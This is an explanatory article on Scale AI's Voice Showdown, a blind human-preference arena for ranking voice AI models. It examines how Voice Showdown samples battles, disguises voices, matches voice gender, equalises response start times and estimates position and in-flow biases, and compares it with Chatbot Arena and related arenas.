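# Voice Showdown: Scale AI's preference arena for voice models

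## What Voice Showdown is and where it came from

Voice Showdown is a public ranking of AI voice models, which people talk to instead of typing. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched it on 20 March 2026. The ranking is based on choices made by users of ChatLab, Scale's chat application. When a user is talking to one model, ChatLab sometimes also gives them a second model's answer to the same spoken prompt. It hides the names of both models, and the user picks the answer they prefer. Scale calls each comparison a battle.

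Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) announced the project in a blog post, *Voice Showdown*, and Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) described the method in a technical post with the same title, published the same day. The votes feed two leaderboards. In both, the user speaks and then compares two answers, which are written in Dictate and spoken in Speech-to-Speech (S2S).

Eleven models took part at launch. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio and GPT Realtime and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni compete on both the Dictate and S2S boards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3n appear only in Dictate, as do Mistral's Voxtral Small and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, xAI's Grok Voice and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 appear only in S2S. A model that speaks usually offers several voices, so Scale also counts model-voice pairs, each made up of a model and one of its voices. There were 52 of these on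 18 March 2026. Users spoke more than 60 languages. Scale calls Voice Showdown the first preference arena for voice AI, but that claim is disputable.

Voice Showdown is free for users. According to VentureBeat's launch-day report, they get access to leading models that would otherwise require several $20-a-month subscriptions, and in return they occasionally vote. Battles come up on fewer than one in twenty voice prompts.

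Voice Showdown is a test of voice models. OpenAI and xAI have models in it, but Scale and Anthropic do not. Some press coverage described it differently. JBizNews' *Scale AI Launches ‘Voice Showdown’ To Rival OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic*, reposted from the financial news site Benzinga, presented the launch as a move against those three companies and called Voice Showdown a "model" with two evaluation modes.

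### How voice models differ

The older way to build a voice assistant is a pipeline of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model writes an answer to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey of ways to connect the two, describes this "cascaded" design as the simplest to build but prone to errors and delay. Mistakes carry forward, so if the recogniser writes "fifteen" when the user said "fifty", the language model answers the wrong question. Each step also takes time. The transcript also loses most of what a voice conveys besides words, such as sarcasm or worry.

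The alternative is a model that takes in the audio itself. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes one such model, treats OpenAI's GPT-4o as the milestone because it could hold a spoken conversation without converting speech to text. Scale calls models that take in sound directly "audio-native" and built Voice Showdown for them. Some of these models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, reply in text, and others, such as Grok Voice, reply in speech. Voice Showdown has a separate leaderboard for each type of reply.

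It is unclear how much the difference between a pipeline and an audio-native model matters in practice. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two audio-input models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with pipelines that used the same underlying language model, so that any gap would come from the handling of speech. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio did not. The pipelines did better than the end-to-end models in background noise. These end-to-end models retained information about how a person had spoken but failed to use it.

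Voice Showdown includes neither of those two models, and newer ones may well behave differently. But Scale set out to test noisy everyday speech, and all eleven models it compares are audio-native, so Voice Showdown cannot show whether a good speech recogniser feeding a strong text model would have beaten them. Gosai and colleagues mention that GPT-5 and Claude, unlike the Gemini 3 models, did not accept audio directly through their APIs, which presumably explains why neither appears.

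Both leaderboards test turn-based conversation, in which the user speaks and stops before the model answers. People on the telephone interrupt, talk over each other and change their minds mid-sentence. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as they do. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 can do this and lets users pause without cutting them off. It also routes their queries to OpenAI's newest text models, so a current voice product can be full-duplex and still rely on a separate text model, much as a pipeline does. Scale plans to add a full-duplex mode.

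### What a preference arena is

A preference arena ranks models by having people choose blind between two models' answers to the same prompt. The format comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website that university researchers, most of them at Berkeley, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or rejects both, and sees the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into one rating per model, roughly as chess federations rate players.

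*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing tests of language models by whether their questions are fixed or fresh, and whether they score answers against a known right answer or by human preference. Most tests use fixed questions with known answers because these are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But the questions are rarely open-ended and can leak into later models' training data, and for many tasks nobody can write down the right answer. An arena uses fresh questions and scores the answers by human preference.

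Asking people to choose between two answers is also practical. Thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, but most can say which answer they prefer. A vote only records which answer the voter liked, so a voter who does not know the subject may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, which reduces this concern for typed questions but does not settle it for spoken ones.

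Chatbot Arena grew into a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, when it counted more than 5 million monthly users. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports a community of over 10 million people and tens of millions of votes. Scale was entering a field with a large incumbent, though one that had become known for text.

### Scale's case for a new test

Gu and colleagues argue that voice models have advanced faster than the tests for them. They write that most voice benchmarks do not use real human speech and very few are multilingual. Typically, a program reads out questions written for the test, producing clean audio without hesitation. VentureBeat also criticized the use of synthetic speech, English-only prompts and scripted test sets. ChatLab's users speak from wherever they are, with their own accents and background noise, and some lose track of what they are saying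 mid-sentence.

English accounts for 65% of battles. The other 35% are spread over some sixty languages, among which Gosai and colleagues single out Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese, Hindi and French. That is far more variety than an English-only test offers, but most of the sixty must each account for well under 1% of battles. The number of languages therefore describes the range of people speaking and does not mean that Scale can rank models in each language.

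Gu and colleagues report that 81% of the prompts are conversational or open-ended, and conclude that automated metrics cannot score them. In the technical post's breakdown, chitchat makes up 40% of prompts, "open QA" 33% and brainstorming 8%, which also totals 81%. Technical tasks make up less than 3% each. People evidently use voice and text for different things, since coding alone made up 12.4% of prompts in Scale's earlier text arena.

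Relying on human preference seems right for chitchat and brainstorming, since no answer key exists for a chat about someone's day. Open QA is easier to check. In the classification scheme for its text arena, Scale defined it as factual questions that call for a longer answer, such as one about the benefits of exercise. An answer to that question can be false, and a grader with reference material could catch the error. If Scale sorted the spoken prompts by the same definition, a third of them are at least partly checkable. VentureBeat's description of human preference as "the only credible signal" therefore goes further than the numbers support. Still, a checker would miss whether the answer was pleasant to listen to and pitched at the right level, and asking people is the obvious way to find out.

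### From SEAL Showdown to Voice Showdown

Scale had made much the same case about text six months earlier. On 22 September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a preference arena for text models named after the company's Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) criticized popular public leaderboards for relying on hobbyists, whose interests may not match the general public's, and for combining all voters' preferences into one score. The criticism was clearly aimed at LMArena, which Bloomberg named as the rival in its headline, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

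Scale used a crowd it already had, the contributors around the world whom its Outlier platform employs to produce and label training data. It gave them a chat application called Playground. Outlier's *Introducing Playground* advertised free access to premium models worth up to $200 a month, with monthly message limits that contributors could extend by joining a "Data Training" programme. Voting was optional and unpaid. Because Scale knew who its contributors were, it could break the rankings down by country, age, education and language. It found early on that Gemini did better with non-English users than with English ones.

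The text arena also differed from Chatbot Arena in where it compared models. Chatbot Arena draws two models at random for a visitor who has come to try them out. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), Showdown starts with a user who is already talking to a model they chose, then compares that model with another on the user's next prompt. The votes therefore come from ordinary use. Voice Showdown kept this arrangement and most of the text version's statistical methods, and added safeguards for sound.

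It is less clear whether the new crowd was more representative. Users were spread across several regions, with 32.3% in Asia, 25.0% in North America, 20.4% in Europe and 8.6% in Africa. About 60% of participants had taken part in three battles or fewer, so the rankings did not rest on a small group of enthusiasts. But the median age was 31, and Scale AI reported that 88.6% had a college degree and 56.6% an advanced or professional one. The first figure includes people still enrolled in college, and the second includes anyone with a bachelor's degree and a job in a professional field. Even so, users were much more educated than the general public. Gosai and colleagues give languages for the voice battles but no ages or levels of education, so the text figures are the best available guide to who is voting.

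The first text ranking, in September, covered 13 entries and placed OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Scale AI added several models in November 2025 and was surprised that users ranked GPT-5, a related model, well below other models. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) announced on 9 March that a new research hub, Scale Labs, would extend the work of the SEAL lab. Voice Showdown, one of the hub's early publications, followed eleven days later.

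By then Scale was calling the application ChatLab, which appears to be Playground under a new name or its direct successor. It had been open only to Scale's contributors. According to VentureBeat, there were more than 500,000 of them, and roughly 300,000 had submitted at least one prompt. When Scale launched Voice Showdown, it opened a waitlist to the public.

Gu and colleagues report over 29 million Showdown prompts from more than 300,000 users, about a hundred per user. That total includes text prompts as well as voice prompts, whether or not a vote followed. For the voice findings, they refer to "thousands of blind comparisons".

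## How an everyday conversation becomes a vote

Suppose someone opens ChatLab in Speech-to-Speech mode, picks GPT Realtime and asks what to cook with leftover rice. Usually GPT Realtime answers, but occasionally the app turns the question into a battle.

### Which prompts lead to a battle

According to Gosai and colleagues, Scale never runs a battle on an utterance shorter than five seconds. It also filters out greetings and filler such as "okay", "got it" and "thanks", which almost any model can handle. The rice question would pass both tests but would probably still get only one answer, because fewer than 5% of voice prompts lead to a battle.

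These filters make sense for a ranking, but they remove some ordinary uses of a voice assistant. Asking for the time in Tokyo takes about two seconds, which is under the five-second minimum, so Voice Showdown doesn't measure which model answers that best. The minimum may also help models that mishear people, because mishearing was the leading cause of speech-to-speech losses on the shortest prompts that Scale included.

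The median prompt lasts 11 seconds, or about 27 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Three-quarters are under 20 seconds. A few run past 40, usually because the user is describing a situation in detail. These figures cover only prompts that led to battles, so the typical voice prompt on ChatLab is probably shorter.

The prompts are mostly chitchat and open factual questions, and the topic of a prompt affects how easily a battle can separate two models. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 typed prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations.

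Casual spoken prompts are more like requests for film recommendations than programming questions. Two models of quite different ability may answer them equally well, in which case the vote depends on tone, length or voice. Such votes may fairly reflect what people want from a chat, but they make a high rank in Voice Showdown weak evidence that a model reasons well.

### Choosing the opponent

Every battle compares the in-flow model, the one the user was already talking to, with an opponent that Scale's software chooses. The eight models in Dictate can form 28 pairs and the six in S2S can form 15, and Scale needs battles for all of them.

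It uses a rule from Chatbot Arena that favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. In Scale AI's 2025 report on the text arena, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to

√(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1))

Here N is the number of battles the pair has already had, and V is the estimated variance of the results, which is highest when the two models win about equally often. The first square root is the current uncertainty in the pair's win rate (its standard error), and the second is what it would be after one more battle. A pair's chance of selection therefore depends on how much one more battle would reduce that uncertainty.

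Take two evenly matched pairs, one with 20 battles behind it and the other with 500. Ignoring ties, V is 0.25 for both.

| Battles so far | Uncertainty now (percentage points) | After one more battle | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11.180 | 10.911 | 0.269 |
| 500 | 2.2361 | 2.2338 | 0.0022 |

The reduction is about 121 times as large for the 20-battle pair, so that pair is about 121 times as likely to come up. If these were the only two pairs, the 20-battle pair would at first take more than 99% of the draws. The variance matters much less than the count. If one model in the 20-battle pair had won 90% of the battles, V would fall to 0.09, but the pair would still be about 72 times as likely to come up as the evenly matched 500-battle pair.

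Chiang and colleagues measured the rule's benefit by simulating votes from ratings fitted to 213,576 real votes. Choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes than the rule did to estimate head-to-head win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the models' overall ratings. A leaderboard shows overall ratings, so the benefit there is probably small. Scale also uses the rule to stop battles from simply following the models' popularity. Users of the text arena talked to GPT-4.1 far more than to any other model, and Gu told VentureBeat that newcomers "go for the big names".

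The battles that Scale runs only approximate the rule, because users choose their own models. The software first draws a pool of pairs according to the rule, then looks for users who are already talking to one of the models in a pair. A battle between Phi-4 Multimodal and Gemma 3n, for example, cannot happen until someone is talking to one of them, whereas a battle that includes a popular model can usually happen sooner. Scale AI found that battles in the text arena were more evenly distributed than users' own choices of model, but it has not published the same comparison for voice. In S2S, limits on which voices can be paired further restrict the possible battles.

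Chatbot Arena's original method corrected for uneven sampling by giving more weight to votes on pairs of models that were rarely matched. The formula Gosai and colleagues give for Voice Showdown weights every vote equally, so pairs that are compared often have more influence on the ratings. This would matter if a model did unusually well or badly against one frequent opponent.

*Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes a ranking that also collects comparisons from people using everyday apps, but prioritises battles between models of similar strength, which helps settle their order. Scale's rule favours such pairs only slightly, through the variance, and mostly evens out the number of battles per pair.

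### Casting the vote

In the text arena, users could decline a battle before either answer appeared. If they could decline after reading both, they might do so mainly when the choice was hard. Gosai and colleagues write that they largely extended the text arena's method, so the voice version presumably lets users decline at the same point.

Over half of battles occur after the first turn of a conversation (one message and its reply), and some occur after more than twenty turns spread over several sessions. In these battles, the opponent has to continue a conversation the user has been having with another model, much as it would if the user had switched models. In Chatbot Arena's early data, by contrast, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and both models started with no prior conversation.

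However long the conversation, the user compares only one answer from each model. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people exchange at least three messages with both models before judging them, and the median conversation ran to six turns. That kind of test can detect a model that people like at first but find tiresome by the fifth reply. In a Voice Showdown battle, the user can judge one model's fifth reply to be worse than another's, but doesn't get five replies from each to compare.

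In Dictate, the two written answers appear side by side. In S2S, the user must listen to at least three seconds of each spoken answer before voting, and the in-flow model's voice is changed to make it harder to recognise. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* has the same minimum, but its users compare programs that read text aloud, and a few words may be enough to tell whether a voice sounds natural. In S2S, what the answer says also matters, and three seconds is only seven or eight words, about enough for "Leftover rice is perfect for making a quick". The minimum stops people from voting without listening at all, but it does not ensure that they hear the whole answer. They can read the rest in a transcript beside each answer, so some S2S votes must depend partly on reading.

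The user can then choose the left answer, the right answer, both or neither. "Both" and "neither" count as ties, so the ratings don't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. After an S2S vote, the app asks what was wrong with the losing answer. Users can add a written explanation in either mode, but none of this extra feedback affects the ratings.

### What follows the vote

According to Scale AI's description of the text arena, the app reveals the models' names after a vote and keeps the winning answer in the conversation. It also nudges the user to switch to the winner, but the user can stay with the old model. After a tie, the conversation continues from the in-flow model's answer.

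VentureBeat reports that after a voice vote, the app switches the user to the winning model for the rest of the conversation. Neither of Scale's launch posts mentions this. Scale may have changed the app since 2025, or VentureBeat may have described the nudge as an automatic switch.

Critics of Chatbot Arena had complained that visitors cast throwaway votes because they had little stake in the result. VentureBeat argues that switching users to the model they vote for "discourages casual or dishonest voting". A ChatLab user who votes at random might end up talking to a worse model.

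This gives people only a small reason to vote carefully. Users of the text arena could change models whenever they liked. If the same is true in voice mode, undoing a careless vote takes a tap or two, and even less effort if there is only a nudge. If a tie leaves the user with the in-flow model, as the text report implies, an impatient user who is happy with that model can also press "both" without comparing anything. Switching might therefore turn some careless votes into ties instead of preventing them.

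It could also distort careful votes. The app asks, "Which response do you prefer?" If the vote also chooses the user's next model, the user has to consider that choice too. Someone might prefer one of the two rice recipes but want to continue with the model they have been using all week. They cannot tell which recipe came from that model, so the safe choice is to declare a tie.

Other researchers have tied votes more closely to their consequences. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) showed programmers two suggested pieces of code, and they voted by inserting one into the file they were working on, so a bad choice left them with bad code to fix. They took a median of seven seconds to decide, which suggests that they looked at both. They could also ignore both, and usually did, since more than 4.5 million suggestions produced only 11,604 votes. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.62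 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. But the two arenas differed in their tasks as well as their stakes, so this does not show whether higher stakes made the votes more honest.

Scale could test the claim directly by switching a random half of its voters and leaving the others where they were, then checking whether the switched group listened for longer or agreed with each other more. It has published no such test. The nearest evidence is Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5, from November 2025. Because GPT-5 had ranked low in the text arena, Scale asked annotators to write prompts to compare it with twelve other models. GPT-5 lost most of its battles against eleven of them. For this one model, people who were testing it reached much the same verdict as people in the middle of their own conversations. This is reassuring about the arena's votes, but it also suggests that people can reach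 the same verdict when their vote doesn't affect which model they use next.

Careless votes can move a model further on a leaderboard with many models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they followed moved by five places. The dataset had 64 models, so a small change in rating could move a model past several others. Voice Showdown ranks far fewer models. If careful voters preferred a model 70% of the time and a tenth of all votes were random, the model would still win 68% of the time. Random votes would mainly affect the order of models that were already nearly tied.

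Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows what share of votes is careless, and that a careless vote looks like a sincere but unusual one. They suggest checking whether each person's votes produce a ranking similar to everyone else's. This would be difficult for Scale because in its text arena, people with fewer than twenty battles each accounted for 95.3% of all battles, so most people cast too few votes to check. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which may make them think harder. Voice Showdown invites written explanations but does not require them.

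### Who the voters are

Scale has not published the ages, education or countries of the people who vote on voice models, how many voters there are, or how many battles each has taken part in. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* does not give these details either. The nearest guide is the text arena's users, who are young and highly educated. In September 2025, 58.2% of them were under 35, 7.4% were 55 or over, and 5.1% had a high school education or less.

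These details are probably more reliable than what people tell an anonymous website about themselves. Scale verified the users, limited each to one account, and worked out their education from their résumés. It could presumably do the same for contributors who use voice.

Voice users may be a different group from text users, though. People who find typing slow or difficult, for example, might be more common among them. Gosai and colleagues mention Hindi among the main languages other than English in voice battles, but it was not among the ten most common languages in the text arena. English had almost the same share in both arenas, at 64.8% for text and 65% for voice, which suggests some continuity.

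Voters' ages could affect the rankings a good deal. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, choosing them by age, ethnicity and politics, and had them compare 28 text models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

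Gu reported a similar pattern in Scale's text arena. Claude and ChatGPT tied for the lead among users aged 18 to 30, while Gemini tied with them among users over 50. No one has published the breakdown for voice, but if age affects those preferences in the same way, a pool with more older people could produce a different leaderboard. Models would move fewer places in a list of six or eight than in a list of 28. Hearing loss and unfamiliar accents might make age matter more for speech than for text, but that is a guess.

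Petrova and colleagues dealt with this problem by adjusting their results to match census data. Scale could try something similar, since it knows who its contributors are. It would have to decide which population to match, such as all adults or only those who use voice assistants. It would also need enough older voters, because giving a handful of people a large weight makes a ranking less certain.

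### What "global" and "real-world" can mean

Scale advertised the text arena as offering "representative rankings from a global user base", and Gu and colleagues also describe Voice Showdown's user base as global. It is global in that people on six continents take part, and their many languages can reveal failures that English speakers alone would not encounter.

Scale's pool of voters is varied, but its published figures don't show that it represents the world's population. Asia has almost three-fifths of the world's people but supplied under a third of users in the text arena, while North America has less than a tenth and supplied a quarter. English accounts for 65% of voice battles, so a model can also rank well overall while serving speakers of many other languages badly.

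The term "real-world" fits the prompts, which come from people's own conversations, better than it fits the voters. Before the launch, every voter was a Scale contributor. Bloomberg reported that the pool included physicians, lawyers and physicists as well as everyday users, but many people who label training data must have far more practice than the average person at comparing AI answers.

That experience could help people notice errors that others would miss. It could also give them professional habits, such as rewarding a thorough answer when a casual user would prefer a short one. Gu criticised other leaderboards for relying on hobbyists, and Chiang and colleagues had expected hobbyists and researchers to make up most of Chatbot Arena's users. Scale has replaced the hobbyists with another unusual group. This group may well be closer to the general public, but Scale has not shown this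 by putting the same voice battles to a sample of the public.

The votes also come from people chatting on ChatLab, who need different things from a voice model than someone telling a car to find a petrol station or arguing with an airline's automated phone line. *Inclusion Arena* and Copilot Arena get closer to such uses by placing comparisons inside the products where people already work. Scale's results are most relevant to people who want a general-purpose assistant to talk to.

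The public waitlist may gradually change who votes. New members will probably include more people who have never labelled data, and perhaps more of the enthusiasts Scale wanted to avoid relying on. Scale updates the rankings daily, so a model's rating could rise or fall just because the voters had changed. Separate results for contributors and newcomers would show whether this was happening.

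## Keeping spoken comparisons blind and fair

In Dictate, hiding the models' names makes the vote mostly blind, because the user sees only two pieces of text. In S2S, the user also hears each answer, and someone who has been talking to GPT Realtime for ten minutes would recognise its voice if one of the two answers used it. In *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, a review of how a speaker's identity affects what listeners understand, Wu and Cai (2026) put the time people need to identify a voice as familiar at around 200 to 300 milliseconds, much less than the three seconds of each answer that S2S voters must hear.

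A user who recognises their current model might vote for it out of loyalty, or against it out of curiosity about the other one. Neither vote would reflect the quality of the answers.

### Changing the voice

Scale's solution is to change the in-flow model's voice during a battle. The same model answers, but in a different voice from its own catalogue. Gosai and colleagues define the set of possible battles for a given user as

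C = {((m_in, v₁), (m, v₂)) : v₁ ∈ V(m_in) \ {v_in}, m ∈ M_S \ {m_in}, v₂ ∈ V(m)}

Here m_in is the in-flow model and v_in is the voice the user currently hears. V(m) is the set of voices that model m offers, and M_S is the set of S2S models. The in-flow model can use any of its voices except the current one, and its opponent can be any other S2S model in any of that model's voices.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its realtime models cannot change voice within a session once they have spoken. To change GPT Realtime's voice partway through a conversation, ChatLab presumably has to open a new session and pass along the conversation so far. GPT Realtime would then be in much the same position as the opponent, which also joins partway through.

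The formula rules out the user's current voice only for the in-flow model, so the opponent can still use that voice if the two models share it. In *What are the new GPT Realtime voices?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who queried the system found that GPT Realtime 1.5 had added no new voices. Suppose a user is talking to GPT Realtime in the Marin voice. The formula allows GPT Realtime to answer as Coral while GPT Realtime 1.5 answers as Marin. The user would then mistake GPT Realtime 1.5 for the model they had been using, and a vote cast out of loyalty would go to the wrong model. Scale's software may prevent this, since Gosai and colleagues also write that the pool of candidates "excludes the user's currently selected voice", which could mean for both models.

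Shared voices could also be useful. If both models answered as Coral, the basic sound of the voice would be the same, so the user would be comparing what each model said and how it said it.

### Matching voices by gender

Some people prefer feminine or masculine voices regardless of what the voice is saying. *Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (2026) reports that 53.8% of participants preferred a female voice for a driving assistant, 30.0% a male one and 16.2% a robotic one. Both men and women tended to prefer female voices. This preference may not carry over from stressful driving to casual conversation, but if it did, a model would gain an advantage whenever it answered in a feminine voice and its opponent did not.

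Scale therefore adds one more condition to the formula:

G(v₁) = G(v₂)

Scale labels every voice as masculine or feminine, so the user hears two masculine voices or two feminine ones. Even a neutral-sounding voice has to be given one of these labels.

VentureBeat credits this rule with "eliminating gender preference bias". The rule does stop a model from winning because its voice is feminine and the other is masculine, but two voices of the same gender can still differ in many ways. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had listeners compare synthetic voices reading the same words, and most comparisons were between voices of the same sex. Listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. When asked which agent they would rather talk to, they also favoured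 more variation in pitch.

Pace and intonation are arguably part of what a voice model should get right, so it makes sense for them to affect the vote. It is harder to justify letting loudness affect it. Girard and colleagues set all their recordings to the same speech level, but Gosai and colleagues do not mention doing so. A louder model might have an advantage with someone listening on a busy street.

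### Which pairs remain

Qwen 3 Omni illustrates how the two rules work together. Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops it, lists two male voices, Ethan and Aiden, and one female voice, Chelsie, for the openly available version. Suppose ChatLab offers all three, and the opponent has two male voices, M1 and M2, and two female voices, F1 and F2. When Qwen 3 Omni is the in-flow model, the possible pairs depend on which voice the user has been hearing.

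| User's current voice | Voices Qwen 3 Omni can use | Pairs before gender matching | Pairs after gender matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethan | Aiden, Chelsie | 8 | Aiden–M1, Aiden–M2, Chelsie–F1, Chelsie–F2 |
| Aiden | Ethan, Chelsie | 8 | Ethan–M1, Ethan–M2, Chelsie–F1, Chelsie–F2 |
| Chelsie | Ethan, Aiden | 8 | Ethan–M1, Ethan–M2, Aiden–M1, Aiden–M2 |

Gender matching halves the number of pairs in each case. It also means someone who chose Chelsie always hears two masculine voices in a battle, because Qwen 3 Omni has no other feminine voice. If the opponent had only feminine voices, that user could not have a battle against it.

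A model with more voices allows more voice pairs. OpenAI's documentation lists ten built-in realtime voices. If ChatLab offered all ten for GPT Realtime, nine would remain after the swap, and each could be paired with two of the opponent's voices, making 18 possible pairs. A model with only one voice could never be the in-flow model in a battle, but it could still be an opponent.

Scale needs only one eligible pair to run a battle, so having few pairs does not necessarily mean few battles. But having few pairs does make the disguise less effective. A regular user of Qwen 3 Omni may well have tried all three voices and would recognise Aiden even if they normally use Ethan. xAI's *Grok Voice* page lists five voices for its voice agent, and a user could get to know those fairly quickly too.

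If the app reveals the models' names after voice votes, as it does in the text arena, frequent voters will also gradually learn which voices belong to which company. But frequent voters were rare in the text arena.

### What the swap leaves out

Because of the swap, users never judge their current model in the voice they chose for it. Someone who picked GPT Realtime largely because they like the Marin voice hears it in a battle as Coral or Sage instead, and may prefer an opponent they would have rejected if they had heard Marin. The swap makes the comparison fair by not favouring the familiar model, but the result does not tell users whether switching would improve on what they have.

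It also makes a model's most popular voice one of the least likely to appear when that model is in-flow. Suppose 80% of Qwen 3 Omni's users talk to Ethan, 10% to Aiden and 10% to Chelsie. If Scale chose evenly among the pairs in the table, Ethan would speak in only 10% of these users' battles, and Aiden and Chelsie in 45% each. Ethan could appear more often when Qwen 3 Omni was the opponent, because the swap does not restrict the opponent's voice.

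This could affect the rankings, because Scale combines all of a model's voices into one rating and some voices win much more often than others. If most people choose a model's best voice, the battles will underrepresent that voice. If most people keep a mediocre default voice, the battles will make the model seem better than it usually sounds.

There is still a good reason to give both models an unfamiliar voice. Wu and Cai describe experiments in which people understood speech more slowly and less accurately when it came from several speakers rather than one. Swapping the in-flow model's voice means the listener has to adjust to both models instead of only the opponent.

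### Starting both answers together

Models also differ in how quickly they respond, so ChatLab holds both answers back until each model has produced its first token, or small piece of output. Gosai and colleagues write the starting time as max(TTFT_A, TTFT_B), where TTFT stands for "time to first token". If one model takes half a second and the other takes two seconds, both answers start after two seconds.

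In Dictate, this equalises only the start, so a model that writes faster can still finish sooner. In S2S, answers play at speaking pace, so generating audio faster than that makes little difference to the listener.

In S2S, answer A always plays before answer B, but playback still waits for both models so that the user can't tell which one was slow. Otherwise, the user would experience only model A's delay, because model B could prepare its answer while A was speaking.

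Scale's text arena instead let each answer load at its own pace and then adjusted the ratings statistically for loading time. Scale AI found that users somewhat preferred slower answers, other things being equal, and suggested that they might take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking. The adjustment moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Holding back the faster answer is a cleaner solution because it prevents most of the effect instead of estimating it afterwards.

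The drawback is that the rankings don't reflect how long each model takes to start answering. A model that gives a better answer after four seconds of silence isn't penalized for the delay. That delay may not matter much in a text chat, but in a spoken conversation the user may wonder whether the model heard them and start repeating the question. Someone who votes for a slow model and then switches to it might notice the problem only after voting.

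Companies that sell voice models think speed matters, and xAI advertises "sub-second latency" for Grok Voice. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a test in which people make a separate live call to each of two models, for example to book a dental appointment, and then choose between them. Callers can therefore experience each model's delays. Anyone choosing a model for a telephone service would need evidence from live calls like these as well as Scale's S2S ranking.

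### Playing one answer first

Listeners have to hear two spoken answers in sequence, without being able to look back and forth as they could with text, and the order can affect their judgement. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* traces this problem to 1860, when Gustav Fechner observed that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which one they lifted first. Researchers have since found similar errors in hearing, including judgements of loudness.

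Other listening tests vary the playback order. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) collected 20,000 preferences between pairs of spoken answers, played in random order. Annotators had to hear both answers in full and could not read them. Girard and colleagues played every comparison in both orders, to different listeners, and their statistical model accounted for each listener's own tendency to favour the first or second voice.

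ChatLab always plays answer A first. This does not favour any particular model as long as each is answer A about half the time. Gosai and colleagues do not explain how Scale assigns positions, but the in-flow model's position must vary, because they estimated the effect of position separately from the effect of being the in-flow model.

The order could matter more because the three-second minimum lets a user hear all of answer A but only the start of answer B, although they can still read the rest.

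### The biases that remain

Scale estimates how much the vote is affected by an answer's position and by whether it came from the in-flow model, which is the one the user was already using. It adjusts its baseline ratings for both effects. A positive position estimate means that users favour answer A, and a positive in-flow estimate means that they favour the in-flow model.

| | Dictate | S2S |
| --- | --- | --- |
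| Position | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| In-flow model | 0.01 | about 0 |

These effects are small. In Scale's formula, a coefficient of 0.05 means that answer A would win about 51.2% of battles between two equally good models, ignoring ties. Gosai and colleagues attribute this slight advantage to A's audio playing first. That is plausible, but they give no margin of error. Reliably distinguishing 51.2% from 50% would take roughly 6,000 battles without ties, possibly more than Scale had. The advantage could be partly or entirely due to chance, and either way it is too small to matter much.

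Gosai and colleagues take the near-zero in-flow coefficients as evidence that users do not systematically prefer their current model and that changing the voice works. The first conclusion is reasonable, because the S2S coefficient should be clearly positive if users often recognised their current model and voted for it out of loyalty. But the estimate cannot rule out a small preference. With 3,000 battles, for example, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way.

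The evidence that the swap itself works is weaker, because Scale has not reported what happens without it. Perhaps users would have shown no preference for their current model even if they had recognised its voice. Scale could test this by leaving the voice unchanged in a random sample of battles and comparing the results.

The average could also be near zero because opposite effects cancel out, with some users recognising their model and staying loyal to it while others recognise it and vote for something new. The low coefficient is a little surprising, because if people chose models that suited their tastes, they should prefer those models' answers somewhat more than other users do, even in a perfectly blind test. Maybe many choose a model because it is well known, as Gu suggested, and don't particularly like its answers.

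The in-flow coefficient also does not measure whether voters recognise a company's style. They might identify Grok by its jokes or an OpenAI model by its intonation, and the transcripts give them further clues. If they liked the company and voted for its models whenever they recognised them, those models' ratings would rise whether they were in-flow or not, and the in-flow coefficient could still be zero. Scale could measure recognition directly by asking some users, after they vote but before it reveals the names, to guess which company made each model.

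## From votes to ratings

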